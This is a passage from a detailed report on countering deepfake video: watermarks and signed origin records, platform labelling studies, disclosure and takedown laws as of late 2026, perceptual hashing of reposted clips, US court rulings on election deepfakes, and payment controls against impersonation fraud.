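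These tests mostly cover ordinary handling rather than deliberate attempts to remove a mark. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can remove marks hidden in an image's pixels by having a model reconstruct the image. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) tests whether an attacker can forge a watermark, making unmarked video appear marked. Forgery would help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as synthetic, since a false watermark would be more persuasive than a bare denial.

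### The Kerch bridge videos

Ukraine attacked the Kerch Strait bridge, which connects occupied Crimea to Russia, on 16 and 17 November 2026. According to *Crimea bridge strike* (Bahl, 2026), a summary of a France 24 broadcast, several AI-generated videos then spread, falsely showing the bridge collapsed with extensive damage.

One of these videos appeared on Instagram on 16 November, from an account called suetanews. The fact-checkers at Lead Stories ran it through SynthID Detector, Google's public website for finding its own watermark. It found the mark, which meant that someone had made or edited the video with Google's AI. Hive, a commercial detector, put the likelihood that the video was AI-generated at 99.8 per cent.

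The fact-checkers then compared the clip with an Associated Press photograph of the bridge. The photograph showed a railway bridge on the right, but the clip showed a bridge with a different structure that seemed to be for cars. The damage also changed between scenes in the clip, and a search of news sites found no matching pictures. As with the Riyadh clip, the watermark alone could not show whether the scene was generated or a retouched recording, but a retouched recording would probably have shown the railway bridge.

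A second clip with the Sueta logo appeared on X the next day. Its caption said four missiles had hit the bridge and that an arch and the roadway had fallen into the strait. Lead Stories again found Google's watermark, and Hive put the likelihood of AI-generated or deepfake content at 98.6 per cent. But the caption was close to the official account from Ukraine's security service, which said the attack had completely destroyed one of the metal arches and the road span beneath it. Anyone who learned that the video was fake and concluded that the bridge was undamaged would have been wrong.

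Lead Stories found the clips on Instagram and X, which both compress uploads, so the watermark had presumably survived at least one round of re-encoding. Re-encoding removes much of the evidence that a detector such as WaveRep relies on. The fact-checkers could also tell from the watermark which company's software had made or altered the file, which is more specific than a percentage.

Watermarks would have been less useful in the Arup case than they are for adverts. A person in a video meeting has no file to upload to a checking site, although the company that runs the meeting software could examine the incoming video. An advertising platform has the advertiser's original file and can delay the advert while it checks the file.

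### Signed origin records

The main standard for origin records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The public name for the records is Content Credentials. They work in four steps:

1. The camera, editing program or AI service writes a statement of how it made the file, called a manifest.
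2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer or service.
4. A checking program uses the matching public key to confirm the signature, then computes the hash again to confirm that nobody has altered the file.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so a file can carry its history through several changes. A valid record proves who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but the reader still has to trust the signer.

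Origin records can be lost because each one is strictly tied to a particular file. When a platform re-encodes a video, the hash no longer matches, and platforms commonly discard the attached data. Filming a screen with a phone creates a new file without the original record, as does taking a screenshot of a photograph.

C2PA uses a watermark or fingerprint as a backup, which it calls a soft binding. A watermark can carry a key to a copy of the manifest in a database, so software can find the record after a platform strips it from the file. A fingerprint, which software computes from the picture, can serve the same purpose without changing the video. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of methods in September 2026. A false match would attach one video's history to another, so a database with millions of entries needs an extremely low error rate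 for each comparison.

Origin records can also help identify genuine footage. A camera that signs its recordings gives a journalist evidence that the file came from that camera and nobody has altered it. In October 2024 YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label for such videos, according to The Verge's *YouTube takes a baby step toward labeling authentic video* (2024). The label indicates that a real camera recorded the video and that the picture and sound are unaltered.

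A signed origin record could help someone who films a real explosion at night and whose clip a detector would wrongly flag. It would also make it harder for a politician to dismiss a real recording as fake. But a signing camera pointed at a screen would sign a recording of whatever the screen showed, fake or not. A missing record is also no reason to call a video fake, because many genuine eyewitness videos will lack one, either because the phone does not sign them or because they reached the newsroom through a messaging app.

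### Whether platforms show labels

A label is the notice viewers see. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they detect AI content from signals such as content credentials and marks in the file's metadata. Researchers have tested how often the labels appear.

| Test | Period | Material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
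| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 43 realistic fakes found through searches on risky topics | 33% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | over 200 images and videos, five platforms | 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 43,798 posts on TikTok | 45%, almost all by the people posting |

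The most recent figures come from Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. It scanned 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram adverts in September 2026, and its detector flagged 3,379 as AI-generated or altered. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that only two of these appeared in adverts whose text mentioned AI. Resemble AI profits from the impression that fakes are common, and some of the flagged files must be real. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would account for more than 300 of them, which would still leave two disclosures among roughly 3,000 files.

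Resemble AI also checked 971 files for origin records and found none. Either Meta had stripped them or the advertisers' files never had any.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a controlled test on 21 September. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 resulting files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, which took only videos. After 24 hours, Instagram had labelled 14 of the 17 files, TikTok 10, X 7 and YouTube 5 of its 8. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a signal that free checking tools could read, so the platforms missed many files that they could have recognised from that signal alone.

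On the three platforms that received both videos and still images, the researchers found labels on 15 of 24 videos (63 per cent) and 16 of 27 images (59 per cent). The samples are too small for that difference to be meaningful. Clips from Google's Gemini were labelled on every platform, while a clip from Kling was labelled only on TikTok.

The researchers also downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok consistently attached a new signed record to the files it had labelled. On the other platforms, a user who downloaded a labelled clip and reposted it elsewhere would usually pass on a file with less information than the original.

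The same researchers collected 10,722 recent posts, mostly by searching for subjects such as floods, war and Donald Trump, and examined a sample of 500. Among the 400 sample posts from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 realistic fakes, using the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers places and events as well as people. Only 14 had a platform's AI label. The true labelling rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 48 per cent, but even at the top of that range, about half of such fakes would have no label. The researchers counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

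Some labels are also easy to overlook because viewers have to open the post's description to see them. This was true of 40 per cent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 per cent of YouTube's.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found much lower rates in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September it labelled all five of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with tools from the same three companies. Five files is a small sample, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

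IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains many of the failures in March. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that Meta wrote its AI notice into ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata, and LinkedIn only the C2PA records. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. A company could mark every file correctly and still get no label if the platform could not read the kind of record it used.

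In October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. In a Washington Post test from the same year, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, no platform kept the Content Credentials on a synthetic video. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI content in bulk. About 55 per cent of the posts had no label or other disclosure, and TikTok had added its own label to only 1.38 per cent. Viewers at that time relied almost entirely on posters to disclose AI content honestly, which offers little protection against fraudsters.

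### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic video, images, sound and text in a form that software can read. Users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. These duties began on 2 August 2026.

A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking, and that deadline has now passed. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

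The AI Act requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it does not name a method or set a minimum success rate. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

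The EU's Digital Services Act places a looser duty on the largest social media companies. They must reduce serious risks to elections, public security and other interests, and the Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. A platform can argue that it reduces the risks by other means.

China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible label on synthetic video and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a clip is definitely, possibly or apparently synthetic, even when the person posting it says nothing.

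India amended its information technology rules in February 2026. Services that make synthetic video must label it prominently and embed lasting metadata or another identifier where technically feasible. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Since fraudsters will answer falsely, the rule's effectiveness against them depends on how well those checks work.

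California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound their systems make, and offer a free public tool that detects it. A 2025 amendment extends the law to large platforms from 2027 and to makers of new cameras and phones from 2028. The platforms will have to show users the origin data they find. A narrower New York law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires adverts to disclose synthetic performers.

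Early compliance with California's law was patchy. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026, examined 13 companies with enough users to be covered. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

### Models that add no mark

Even if company detectors worked perfectly, they would identify only clips made with those companies' tools. TikTok's detector, for example, looks for output from tools made by its owner, ByteDance, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union. A fact-checker with a clip of unknown origin has to try one company's site after another, and even if none finds a match, the clip may have come from a model that adds no mark.

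The maker of an open-weight model can include a watermarking step in the software, but people who run the model on their own computers can remove it. Building the watermark into the model's decoder makes this harder, but a skilled user can still modify or replace the decoder. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also covers providers of open-source systems, so a company that releases its weights in the EU has to mark the model's output.

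Commercial services can mark every video they produce, but open-weight models such as MiniMax's H3 now rival them, and people who run these models themselves can leave out the marks. Romance fraudsters also run live face replacement on equipment they control, so they have no reason to add a mark.

Many people who fabricate news still use the easiest service and make no effort to hide it. The Riyadh tower clip and both Sueta videos carried Google's watermark, and the Sora clips of Antifa protesters still had a visible logo. Watermarks work well against such people. But fact-checkers can most easily prove and publish these cases, so the published cases probably overstate the share of fakes that carry a mark.

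For a newsroom, a missing mark is weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose half of the doubtful clips it receives are fake, and it can find a mark in 40 per cent of those fakes. Then 37.5 per cent of the clips in which it finds no mark would still be fake. Viewers may treat a missing mark as stronger evidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels on some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading content without one.

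From January 2027, California's 2025 amendment will bar websites that distribute AI models from knowingly offering any that leave the required hidden disclosures out of their output. This could make such models harder for casual users in the state to find, but it will not affect copies people already have.

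## Finding and removing copies, and the law behind removal

Once a platform has identified a fake, it can find later copies by recognising the same clip, without a watermark or a detector. It then has to decide whether to remove them. Recognising copies is mostly a technical problem, but removal also depends on the law. In the United States, the law is far stricter about sexual images than about fraud or fabricated news.

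### From report to reappearance

Suppose somebody posts a fake video of a finance minister recommending a trading website. It typically passes through five stages:

1. **Notice.** A viewer, the minister's office or a fact-checker reports the clip, or software finds that it matches a known fake.
2. **Review.** Staff or software check it against the platform's rules and the law.
3. **Decision.** The platform removes the clip, labels it, shows it to fewer people or leaves it alone.
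4. **Removal.** The platform deletes the post, may suspend the account, and adds the clip to its list of known fakes.
5. **Reappearance.** Somebody who saved the clip posts it again, often from a new account and with small changes.

Platforms struggle most with reappearance, as X did with the two fake videos about Senate candidates.

The best measurements of how removed videos reappear concern a genuine video. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of these during upload, so about 300,000 got onto the site before they were removed. The company found more than 800 visibly different versions, some made by filming a screen. Most fakes attract fewer copies than this, and they also get less attention from a platform's staff.

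### How software recognises a photograph

The exact hash in an origin record cannot match an altered copy. A perceptual hash can, because it is a short code that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, which Facebook developed, works roughly like this:

1. The software shrinks the photograph to a small grey square of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It describes the square as a sum of wave patterns, much as a video codec does, and keeps the 256 broadest.
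3. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

To compare two photographs, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. The short codes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two places, the third and the eighth. The codes of two unrelated photographs differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, and a common rule is to treat two photographs as copies if their codes differ in 31 or fewer.

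Re-encoding a video discards fine detail first, but perceptual hashes don't depend on fine detail. A clip that five platforms have compressed in turn may therefore still be easy to recognise as a copy, even if a detector that looks for pixel traces no longer works on it.

Changes to the layout of the picture disrupt matching more, because they also move the broad patterns. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested Facebook's hashes for photographs and for video. Both performed poorly when pictures were cropped or had logos added. For video, removing more than 20 per cent of the picture made a match unlikely, and the paper recommends assuming that videos with more than 10 per cent removed cannot be matched reliably.

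### How software recognises a video

The simplest way to extend this to video is to take a frame at regular intervals and compute a code for each. A 30-second clip sampled once a second gives 30 codes, which take up only 960 bytes. But the codes have an order and a starting point, and *Video Segment Copy Detection Using Memory Constrained Hierarchical Batch-Normalized LSTM Autoencoder* (2019) notes that this makes image hashes hard to apply to video. *Twofold Video Hashing with Automatic Synchronization* (2014) calls the loss of alignment in time an open problem.

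If somebody cuts the first six seconds and the last four from the 30-second clip, the copy starts at the original's seventh second. Software that compares the two second by second from the start will find almost no matches unless the scene barely moves, so it has to try different alignments.

The person then puts a coloured border round the picture, which changes the broad patterns in every frame. Software that finds and removes the border can recover most of the codes. Finally, the person adds 20 seconds of a real news programme before the clip and 20 seconds after it. The table's figures are based on the assumption that two codes no longer match after the trim, because the new samples fall between the old ones during fast movement, and that the border spoils six more.

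| Version | Codes in the upload | Codes that match | Share of the upload | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed to 20 seconds | 20 | 18 | 90% | 60% |
| Trimmed, with a border | 20 | 12 | 60% | 40% |
| Trimmed, with a border, inside a 60-second video | 60 | 12 | 20% | 40% |

If a platform required 80 per cent of an upload's codes to match those of a known fake, it would catch the trimmed copy but miss the other two. To catch the last version, it would have to lower the threshold to 20 per cent, and any 30-second upload that shared six seconds with a known fake would then count as a copy.

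Software can do better by using the order of the codes. In the 60-second video, second 7 of the original appears at second 21, second 8 at second 22, and so on, always 14 seconds later. A dozen matches with the same gap are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Changing the playback speed makes the gap drift, so the software has to allow for that. Comparing every code in the upload with every code in the original takes 1,800 comparisons, whereas comparing two photographs takes only one.

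Published tests mostly cover the easier changes. *Robust Homomorphic Video Hashing* (2020) describes a test on 11,278 clips of two to six seconds, with 5,500 altered versions of each. The paper's method bases its matching score on the longest sequence of codes that two videos share, and it held up well against compression and resizing. Facebook's video hash, which reduces the whole clip to a summary of fixed size, also worked under compression, but it performed much worse when a five-second title screen was added.

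Even perfect matching will flag some videos that contain the same footage but are not copies of the fake. A news report, for example, may show the clip to debunk it. Lip-sync alteration is a worse problem because the mouth takes up only a small part of the frame. The codes of a fake budget speech will be almost identical to those of the genuine speech, so a platform that blocked every match could block the minister's real words. Comparing the sound as well helps in this case, since the fraudsters have replaced it. Photographs with small alterations cause the same trouble. Software can therefore find the copies, but a person still has to check how each upload uses the footage.

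### What review costs

A reviewer can take in a photograph in a few seconds, but watching a 30-second clip in full takes 30 seconds. At the detection and false-positive rates measured on reposted video, the detector WaveRep would flag 11,310 of a million uploads. If each were 30 seconds long, watching them all once would take 94 hours. Reviewing the same number of photographs at five seconds each would take 16 hours. Reviewers who skip through a clip may miss the second or two that has been altered.

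Automated checking also costs more for video than for photographs. Amazon's 2025 list prices for its moderation service, Rekognition, were about $0.001 per photograph and $0.10 per minute of stored video. A 30-second clip therefore cost 5 cents to check, as much as 50 photographs. Submitting one frame per second as a photograph would cut that to 3 cents, but could miss anything that appears only between those frames.

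These figures cover only the time spent looking at the picture. Deciding whether a news clip is false takes much longer, because the checker has to search for other copies, compare the location with photographs and read reports of the event. Lead Stories published its check of the fake Riyadh tower clip a day after the clip appeared. That work would take about as long for a photograph, so the extra time needed for video matters most for simple decisions made in large numbers.

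### Where nobody can scan in time

A live stream has no finished file to compare with a list of known videos. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the Christchurch attack live and that nobody reported it until 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. About 4,000 people had seen the video by the time Facebook removed it. A platform can delay every stream by a few seconds, which gives software a chance to act but is far too short for a person. Some supposed live streams are recordings, and software can match those if the platform already has the clip.

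Video calls are harder still, since the harm may be done before anyone outside the meeting knows about it. Matching could occasionally help with prerecorded meetings like the one at Arup, where the fake director's background and gestures might match an interview on YouTube. The video-call provider would need an index of such interviews and would have to compare every call with it. This would not catch a face that software replaces live, because the impostor's own room and movements are new.

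End-to-end encryption prevents even that. Only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them or compare them with a list. Many of the frauds described here began or continued on WhatsApp, which uses this encryption. If a user reports a contact, WhatsApp receives the latest messages from that contact, but the user has to become suspicious first.

In 2021, Apple proposed that iPhones compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to Apple's storage service. Critics objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The 2020 hashing method is meant to avoid this conflict by working on video that stays encrypted, though somebody would still learn from a match what a person had sent.

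WhatsApp has had more success with a limit that applies regardless of what a message contains. Since April 2020, it has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message has already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said this cut the number of such messages by 70 per cent. The limit also slows the spread of photographs and genuine news.

### How quickly views build up

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical post on Twitter, now X, receives half of all its views within about 80 minutes. If the remaining views keep halving at the same rate, a post will have had about 65 per cent of its views after two hours, 79 per cent after three, and practically all of them after 48.

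Viral posts last longer, so removing them late still prevents some views. In January 2024, sexual deepfake images of Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post had more than 45 million views before X suspended the account, about 17 hours after the post went up. These were still images, which suggests that slow removal has more to do with how a platform responds than with the difficulty of examining video. A 17-hour response would also meet a 48-hour deadline.

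Blocking later copies at upload helps a platform much more than removing copies already posted, because nobody sees a blocked copy. The first copy is harder to catch because nobody has identified it yet.

### What the law requires platforms to remove

| Law | What it covers | Time limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | intimate images and video published without consent | 48 hours | in force |
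| Information technology rules, India | material that a court or the government orders removed; intimate or impersonating material that the person shown complains about | 3 hours; 2 hours | in force |
| Digital Services Act, European Union | anything illegal under EU or national law | none fixed | in force |
| Copyright Act amendment, Denmark | realistic digital imitations of people | none fixed | bill, introduced in October |
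| AB 2655, California | reported deepfakes of election candidates | 72 hours | struck down, appeal filed |

The main federal removal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Congress passed in 2025. A person shown in an intimate picture or video, real or fake, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the material and says in good faith that it was published without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". Publishing an intimate deepfake can lead to two years in prison, or three if it shows a minor.

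The Act does not cover a fake minister in an investment advert or a fabricated explosion, because neither is an intimate depiction. Its wording on copies is also narrow. Each re-encoding produces a different file, so a duty that covered only identical files would reach very few reposts. Platforms can use perceptual hashes to find similar clips, but the Act does not specify how similar two clips must be. It excludes email but does not mention encrypted messaging, and it gives no method for removing content that a company cannot read.

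The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, which make fake nude pictures of real people. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

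Federal law on other kinds of fakes was still developing in 2026. In June a Senate committee approved a bill that would let people report deepfakes for removal, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, though some senators wanted to settle free-speech concerns before a full vote. In September the FTC asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should cover platforms' advertising tools, Newsroom America reported. That proposal is more relevant to fraud, since fake endorsements spread mainly through adverts.

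India's amended rules, in force since February 2026, set the shortest deadlines in the table. Platforms now have three hours to obey a court or government order, down from 36, and two hours to act on an individual's complaint about nudity or impersonation, down from 24. Unlike the American law, the two-hour rule covers a fake of a minister that contains no nudity, if the minister or a representative complains.

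The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal material. The platform must deal with the notice promptly and carefully, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. The platform must also explain its decision to the person who posted the material and offer an appeal. The Act does not itself make deepfakes illegal, so anyone who reports one has to explain which EU or national law it breaks.

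Denmark's proposed amendment to its Copyright Act would give people a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves, so that a notice under the Digital Services Act would have a clear legal basis, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A draft published by the Danish Parliament extended the protection to everyone, including foreign citizens. Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* explains that, under the political agreement behind the bill, people who share an imitation would face no fine or prison sentence. Instead, the authorities could fine platforms that fail to remove it.

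The proposal has moved slowly. The parties agreed on it in June 2025, and the draft gave a starting date of 31 March 2026, later moved to July. The European Commission sent comments in February, according to its IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The government introduced the bill only in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, hoped it would take effect at the new year. Somebody had turned a photograph of her into a video without her consent, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports.

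None of these laws gives platforms more or less time to remove a video than a photograph. The clearest difference between the two in the rules discussed here is in a 2024 Hawaii law on election deepfakes, which required a disclaimer in a video to stay on screen from beginning to end.

### American courts and election deepfakes

Several US states have passed laws against deceptive AI material about candidates, and federal courts have struck down three of them. California passed two such laws in September 2024, shortly after Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advert for Kamala Harris. In the video, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, according to the case page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

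One of the California laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a user's report, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Judge John Mendez ruled against the law in August 2025, in a case that X had joined, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. He relied on section 230, which shields platforms from liability, so the decision did not settle whether such a duty would violate free speech. California has appealed.

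The other law, AB 2839, let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue the person who distributed it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for eastern California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But it found that the law punished only material likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, and left flattering fakes legal. The law also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than people like Kohls, the plaintiff. It required only that harm be reasonably likely, while defamation and fraud, which the US constitution does not protect, generally involve actual harm.

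Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law for similar reasons on 30 January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law banned advertising that showed people doing or saying things they had not done or said, if the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. Park held that nobody could tell in advance what counted as such a risk, and that officials could apply such a loose standard selectively. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

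Minnesota's election law has lasted longer. It targets people who knowingly spread deepfakes to influence an election, and X said it had no such aim. A federal judge rejected X's claim that the law conflicted with section 230, because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's newer law on AI-generated intimate images would be easier to defend than California's, because it does not restrict political speech.

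### Arguments about fast removal

Satirists object that rules against deception spoil jokes. AB 2839 allowed parody with a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers said that a disclaimer of the required size would not have fitted on his videos, and the court agreed that such a notice would "kill the joke". But a label only helps people who see it, and many people saw the Harris video without its maker's warning because Elon Musk reposted it without saying that it was a parody. A possible compromise is to require a label from anyone who reposts a clip as fact, though a platform would find it hard to judge that person's intention in a few hours.

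Fast removal also produces mistakes. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act* argues that people can make false claims, or impersonate the person shown, and that platforms will remove doubtful material to be safe. The person who posted it has almost no way to contest the decision. The Act encourages removal, since a platform risks a heavy penalty for keeping unlawful material but is not liable for removing lawful material in good faith. Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow category and requires a signed statement, and that wrongly removing an intimate picture usually does less harm than leaving one up. That reply does not apply to news, where a government may want a platform to remove, within three hours, a genuine recording of its soldiers shooting civilians, before any fact-checker has finished work.

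The Hawaii case depended partly on whether the state could answer deepfakes with accurate information instead of banning them. The state's expert said that deepfakes are convincing and memorable and may spread too quickly for a correction to work. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation and cited research in which fact-checks by ordinary users reduced its spread. Park found that correction was a workable alternative, and that public education was another, even though it would cost more than a ban.

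The experiments on political deepfakes support the plaintiffs on persuasion, since text deceived participants about as often as video did. They provide little evidence about speed. The estimate that posts get half their views in 80 minutes supports the state on that point, but it applies to written falsehoods as well. How well a correction works also depends on the audience. Many Ukrainians were expecting a fake surrender when Zelensky denied it, whereas the man in Kozhikode had been paying for more than a year when the Indian government debunked a similar clip.

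These objections are much weaker for investment adverts. Free speech law does not protect fraud, satire does not require sending viewers to a fake trading platform, and an advertiser whose genuine advert is delayed for a day loses little. A legislature that wanted fast removal of synthetic video could start with investment adverts, without having to decide what counts as fair political satire.

### Arrests and recovered money

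Removing a clip does not stop the people who made it. Police mostly find them by tracing bank transfers, phone numbers and accounts, and that work is much the same whether the fake is video, audio or text.

Speed matters most for recovering the money. Quick alerts let police freeze or seize the Singapore finance director's payment and helped Fideuram recover more than half of its money. In 2024 the FBI tried to stop payments in 3,020 fraud cases of all kinds, worth $848 million, and banks froze $562 million, or 66 per cent. But the FBI uses this process mainly for recent transfers that it has a chance of stopping, and the frozen money equalled only about 3 per cent of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to its complaint centre that year. Victims of fake investments usually notice too late. The man in Kozhikode reported his loss after 17 months, by which time the earliest payments had probably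 passed through many accounts.

Police do make arrests when suspects work within reach, as the Hong Kong romance ring did. In April 2025, Spanish police announced six arrests over investment adverts that used deepfakes of well-known people and had cost 208 victims about €19 million. When suspects live abroad, investigators need help from foreign police and courts. In November 2026, the United States was still waiting for the extradition of the three men accused of posing as chief executives and lawyers.

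Small losses seldom justify that much work, even when thousands of people have each lost a little money to the same fraudster. Political fakes are even harder to prosecute. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so an American indictment of people in the Storm-1516 network would do little except make it risky for them to travel abroad. People who invent disasters to earn advertising income may not have committed a crime, and they usually lose nothing more than their account.

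## Checks that do not depend on judging the picture

A company can stop a fraudulent payment by learning, through a channel the fraudsters don't control, that the real director never asked for the money. It doesn't have to work out whether the director on the screen was real. A newsroom can likewise establish that a bridge is still standing without working out how someone made a clip of it in ruins. Better video generators don't weaken these checks, but the checks take time and someone has to do them.

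### Four controls on payments

A call-back check confirms a request through a channel the company already knew. The employee leaves the call or chat, finds the supposed sender's number in the staff directory or an old contract, rings it, and asks about the amount and the account. The employee has to start the call and choose the number. AFP (2026), an annual fraud survey by the American Association for Financial Professionals, describes a company whose staff rang to confirm a client's new bank details but used the number in the fraudster's email. The company lost nothing only because its system failed to save the new details and a later transfer bounced.

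The value of requiring two people to approve a payment depends on whether the second person looks at separate evidence. If each approver would miss one fraud in five, two who check independently would miss one in 25, but if the second trusts the first, the pair will still miss one in five. In another case in the AFP survey, a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed through every normal approval step. Senior approvers need separate evidence too. In April 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore-based company authorised a transfer of US$36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from a fake chairman, according to Mothership's *Scammers tricked S'pore-based firm CEO into authorising S$46.5 million transfer* (2026).

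A hold delays the first payment to a new or changed account for a set time, such as two days. It gives doubts time to surface, but it works best alongside a phone call. A Singapore-based petrochemical company received new payment instructions by email on 1 October 2026 and noticed discrepancies in the documents. Waiting did not prevent the fraud because the company put its questions to the fraudsters, who sent a letter with its business partner's signature and stamp. It transferred US$12.8 million on 13 October. According to AsiaOne's *Business email scam loss surges to over $63m* (2026), the company discovered the fraud on 26 October, when the real partner said the money had not arrived.

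As a last control, a company can refuse to start a payment on the basis of a call, message or meeting alone, whoever appears in it, and require a matching contract or order already in its records. It can also cap the total that one person sends to a new account in a week. Fraudsters could easily avoid a cap on single transfers by splitting the sum, as in the Arup case, where the money went out in 15 transfers.

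| Control | Arup, 2024 | Singapore businessman, 2026 | Fideuram, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known contact | Yes. Contact with head office exposed the fraud. | Yes. Contact with the real official exposed it. | Yes, if the chairman had rung the real chief executive. |
| Second approver | Only if that person relied on something other than the video call. | Probably, if anyone else had to approve. | Only if the finance director had checked the request separately. |
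| Hold on new accounts | Only if it lasted about a week. | Unclear, because police did not publish the payment dates. | Probably, because the bank soon noticed irregularities. |
| Limit on what a call can authorise | Yes, if it covered all 15 transfers together. | Only if he had set a low limit on his own account. | Yes, if it applied whatever the sum. |

The call-back check is the only control that would clearly have worked in all three cases. At Arup, a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry, according to Fortune (2024), so a two-day hold might have stopped only the last few transfers. The hold would have been more useful to the finance director in Singapore in 2025, who paid on 26 March and realised his mistake the next day.

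Fideuram already had two people in the chain, but the finance director simply carried out the chairman's request. A size limit alone might not have helped, because nearly €100 million is, according to Il Post, a normal sum for such an operation at a bank that manages €450 billion.

### Why the fraudsters ask for secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement keeps the victim from talking to colleagues, which prevents both the call-back and approval by a second person. A deadline gives the victim a reason to skip any hold on the payment.

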